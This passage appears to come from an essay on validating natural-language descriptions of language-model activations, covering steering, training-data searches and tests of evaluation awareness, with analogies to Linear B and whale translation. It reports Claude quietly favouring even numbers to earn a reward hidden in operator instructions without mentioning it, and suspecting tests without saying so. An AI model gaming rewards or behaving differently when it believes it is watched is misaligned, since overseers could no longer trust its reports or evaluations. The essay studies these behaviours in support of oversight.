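The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or only partly survive reconstruction. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer at which earlier work had located the plan.

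Because of the subtraction, steering tests only the words that the researchers edit. The same description also contained the invented quotation about a white jacket, but the quotation was in both versions, so it mostly cancelled out of Δ. The model would have rhymed with "mouse" whether the quotation was true or false.

The researchers point out another weakness in the rabbit experiment. Adding anything connected with mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan. So they ran a second experiment in which the edit didn't name the expected answer. The user asked for a random odd number, but the operator's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activations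 at the end of the formula, and steered with the average difference from five such descriptions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, and it always answered with a number.

This setting is fragile, since changing the size of the reward in the formula changes how often Claude gives an even number, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour on the public version of the model. They still think the result is evidence that the description captured Claude's belief about what earns a reward.

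### Does steering show that the description is right?

Šekrst and Geld read the same result more cautiously. The difference between the two rebuilt activations carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had told it that even numbers lose points. The result shows that the state affects the choice of number. But the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer, and steering would affect each of these in the same way.

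Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a larger experiment that sharpens this objection. Vitenko trained an NLA for a small Qwen model that reasons in writing before it answers and often interrupts itself with "Wait" to check its work. The last paragraph of each NLA description predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced this paragraph with a fixed text that predicted either a doubt or a continuation of the solution, and rebuilt an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two activations once, at low strength, changed how often the model's next paragraph began with a doubt.

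| Added to the activation | Where the model had carried on | Where the model had written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit that predicts a continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The effects matched the wording. The doubt edit quadrupled the rate of doubt where doubt was rare, and the continuation edit lowered it where doubt was almost certain. The random change had little of either effect. Vitenko kept the strength low because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, which would have hidden the difference in meaning.

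But the edits worked even though the descriptions were poor. The FVE was only 0.30 on reasoning text, against 0.63 on web pages and chats. One description correctly conveyed that the model had just found a contradiction, but it quoted a sentence the model never wrote. Vitenko also acknowledges not testing whether the descriptions were needed. Text written by someone who had never seen the activation might have steered the model just as well.

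Researchers could test whether the original description mattered by making the same edit in the description of an unrelated activation, then steering the model with the activation reconstructed from the edited text. If the model still changed its behaviour as predicted, the original experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn English into activations that the model responds to, but not whether the verbalizer had read the original activation correctly. The same control would help to settle what the rabbit and reward experiments prove.

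Even the link between wording and effect is less dependable than the table suggests. Vitenko averaged the continuation edits from 35 places into one direction and added it repeatedly while the model solved school mathematics problems. This shortened the model's output by 46 per cent and lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reversing that direction made the model express more doubt, as expected, but a direction built from the doubt edits did not.

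An experiment is most informative when rival descriptions predict different results. For example, the bank model may have refused the transfer because it suspected a pretext or because the account belongs to someone else. Steering the model towards "everything is in order" should end the refusal in either case, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. Changing "her mother's account" to "her own account" is a better test, because the model should then make the transfer if only the ownership mattered, but still hesitate if it suspected a pretext.

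Šekrst and Geld propose a routine of this kind for NLA descriptions. Researchers edit a claim about what the activation does. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, they mark the claim as unverified. If it changes, they steer the model with the difference and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. They credit the description in proportion to the predictions it gets right. The verbalizer was trained to write descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation, not to predict the results of such experiments, so it has had no chance to adapt to the test.

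### Evidence from outside the model

Sometimes researchers can check a description against records that predate it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in another language. When the model answered one such message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker writing in English. The message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions already referred to Russian before that word, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

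Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often each language was mentioned in the descriptions of five such conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply appeared, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. A verbalizer that brought up foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

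The mentions began so early, and on so little evidence, that the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If somebody had translated a user's message into English but left the answer in the original language, the model would have learned to guess the user's "real" language from small hints. They searched the data and found such examples.

This is stronger evidence than any reconstruction score, because the training files were independent of the NLA and the search could have found nothing. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would show whether they caused the replies. Even then, more than one description would fit the files. Training on such pairs could teach a model to represent "this user is Russian" or just "the answer should be in Russian", and the descriptions support the first reading over the second but don't prove it.

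Where no such records exist, researchers can compare an NLA with a different kind of tool. When Claude reported 491 instead of the 492 that its rigged calculator had returned, the NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. The researchers then traced which SAE features contributed most to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91, already active while Claude read the problem, contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the calculator.

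People who translate test questions for AI models also combine several checks. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) uses four that don't rely on the translator, including back-translation through a separate system and a judge model from a different family. A script detector found that 274 translations (1.2 per cent) still contained English text they should have replaced, although all had passed the format checks. Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence when each could have failed independently. The NLA and the SAE features meet this condition only partly, since both describe activations of the same model and a researcher chose which features to look at.

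### Changing the conditions when nobody can see the truth

There is no record of whether a model suspects that a conversation is a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken that suspicion and checked whether their measure changed too. For the measure, they took descriptions from 50 random positions in Claude's replies and counted the conversation as "aware" if a grader found signs of the suspicion in at least one description.

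The researchers first compared tests with ordinary use. The grader had flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, so they took 5 per cent as a rough threshold. The share of aware conversations exceeded this threshold on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these ten, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

They also recorded the model's activations on matching prompts with and without a statement that it was being tested, and used the difference to steer it towards or away from awareness of being tested. On all six evaluations where they tried both directions, the measure rose and fell as predicted.

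Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

A measure unrelated to tests would be unlikely to pass all three comparisons, but one that tracked something that usually accompanies tests could pass them. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of exam questions would vary in the same way. The steering result is open to the same doubt as the mouse. The researchers built the push from a prompt about testing, so it may have put the topic of testing into the activations, and the verbalizer would then mention tests whatever the model believed.

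Researchers could separate these possibilities by using cases where the format is misleading, such as a real student who pastes in exam questions for help with revision, or an evaluation carefully disguised as ordinary use. If the measure is high for the student and low for the disguised evaluation, it might be following the format, or the model might have been fooled in both cases. To help distinguish these two explanations, researchers could tell the model plainly that the student's questions are homework and check from its replies that it accepts this.

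The percentages can also be too high or too low. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, checking 50 per conversation would make about 5 per cent of conversations look aware. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the share of conversations in which Claude openly voiced suspicion, partly because 50 random positions can easily miss a short remark in a long reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, and warn that a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20 per cent of the time.

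### A tablet that the decipherer had not seen

Archaeologists once had to judge a translation that no bilingual reader could check. Linear B is a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, and no inscription pairs it with a known language. In 1952, the English architect Michael Ventris proposed sounds for its signs that let the tablets be read as an early form of Greek. A sceptic could object that Ventris had picked those sounds because they produced Greek words.

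The following year, the archaeologist Carl Blegen applied Ventris's sound values to a tablet from Pylos that had not been used in the decipherment. The signs beside drawings of three-legged cauldrons spelled *ti-ri-po-de*, "tripods". Those beside drawings of jars spelled words for "four-handled", "three-handled" and "without handles", and each word matched the number of handles drawn.

The tablet persuaded most scholars because Ventris had assigned sounds to the signs before anyone applied them to it, and its drawings showed what the words ought to mean. Auditing a model organism is the nearest equivalent for an NLA, except that the researchers themselves trained in the property to be found. Ventris also had little freedom to adjust his readings, because the script has fewer than a hundred syllable signs and each had to keep the same sound from one tablet to the next. A verbalizer has billions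 of adjustable parameters and no fixed dictionary, so it can fit far more examples and still be wrong about the next one.

### Whales, and translators that are too clever

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, explain mathematically why a translator's freedom matters. They ask when a computer could learn to translate the calls of sperm whales without any translated examples. Their learner searches a set of possible translators for the one whose output is most plausible as English. They define a correct translation as the one a mermaid fluent in both languages would give.

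You can work out a surprising amount about what words mean from which translations are plausible. Suppose you know no Welsh but have three Welsh sentences about which animal eats which: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. You also know that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon and salmon eat herring. *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". The first sentence repeats *siarc*, and only sharks eat their own kind in this list, so *siarc* is "shark". *Eog* must then be "salmon", and *bennog* "herring".

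To generalise this, Goldwasser and colleagues treat each language as a random network of facts about things. Let *n* be the number of things English describes, *r* the number the whales describe, *d* the average number of facts per thing, and *m* the number of sentences recorded. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how far the two networks agree. With at least 99 per cent probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most of the order of

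log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) · √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

Recording more sentences shrinks only the second term. The first depends on how rich the language is and how much common ground there is. If the agreement α is halved, keeping the first term the same takes four times as many facts about each thing. A richer language is easier to translate because a wrong dictionary produces contradictions in more places.

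In a second model, with no assumptions about grammar, the bound on the error grows with the number of bits needed to describe a translator. Simple translators are safer because they are less able to make the further changes that would keep a mistake from showing. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a whale conversation about a reef, translated one paragraph at a time. A translator that wrongly writes "ocean basin" for "reef" will eventually have sea turtles living at the bottom of the ocean. For the translation to stay plausible, it would also have to change the turtles, and then whatever is said about them.

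This theory gives little assurance that a verbalizer's descriptions are correct. The internals it describes probably have a lot of common ground with English, because the model learned from English text. But the verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can use facts such as where turtles live to make invented descriptions plausible. Goldwasser and colleagues also admit that plausibility is a limited test, since two beings could converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

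Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) develop the idea into a practical test in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*. They translate each turn of a conversation without showing the translator the other turns, then ask a language model whether the translations make more sense in their original order or shuffled. A translator that makes up every turn will score about 50 per cent, because unconnected translations make no more sense in one order than in another.

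To test whether the shuffle score reflects accuracy, they had 15 language models translate Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little available data, including Santali and Dhivehi. They compared the shuffle scores with scores based on the English versions of the articles. When scores were averaged over articles, the two rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.96. For ten invented languages, the correlation was 0.78. For single articles it was only 0.54, so the test is much better at ranking models than at judging one translation.

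The shuffle test can score a good translator too low or a bad one too high. If cows only ever called "I'm here. Where are you?", even a perfect translator would score 50 per cent. If every turn began with a number, a translator that translated only the numbers would score 100 per cent.

Researchers could easily try this on NLA descriptions, since the verbalizer already reads each activation separately. A score near 50 per cent would be alarming. A high score would be less reassuring than it is for whales, because descriptions often quote the latest words of the text, and anyone can put those in order, as with the numbered turns. A high score would then show that the descriptions follow the text, but not that they are right about what the model is doing with it.

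Paradise and colleagues wanted a test that didn't require interacting with animals, because playing recorded sounds to them can harm them. Sperm whales, for example, broke off dives for food when they heard killer whale calls. The researchers also argue that while translators are still poor, listening to many calls is nearly as informative as experimenting and takes far less effort. With language models, simple experiments are easier than observation. Researchers can change an activation and run the model again thousands of times, so they have less reason to rely on whether the descriptions make sense.

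### Choosing a test

Sinaiko and Brislin found that, for translated manuals, back-translation was the cheapest test and deserved the least confidence, while performance testing was the most expensive and deserved the most. The tests for activations don't rank as neatly, because each can catch errors that others miss.

| Test | What it can refute | What it cannot refute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating back | A description that doesn't single out its activation | A false claim about what the activation does | Low per description, once someone has trained the NLA |
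| Asking questions with known answers | A description that is empty or omits a known fact | Claims for which nobody has an answer key | Moderate, since people have to prepare the questions |
| Steering, or removing a component | A claim that predicts the wrong change in behaviour | A rival claim that predicts the same change, and any claim the edit leaves alone | Low for one edit, high for tracing a whole computation |
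| Searching training data or using another tool | A claim about the origin or mechanism of a behaviour, if the evidence contradicts it | Rival claims that fit the same evidence | High, and possible only with access to the data or the model |
| Changing the conditions | A measure that stays put or moves the wrong way | The idea that the measure follows something else that changes at the same time | Moderate, since it takes many conversations per condition |
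| Trying unseen material with known content | A reading that fits only the examples used to develop it | Errors about anything the new material doesn't cover | Low to run, but suitable material is rare |
| Shuffling | Descriptions invented separately at each position | Consistent errors, and false claims about what the model is doing | Low |
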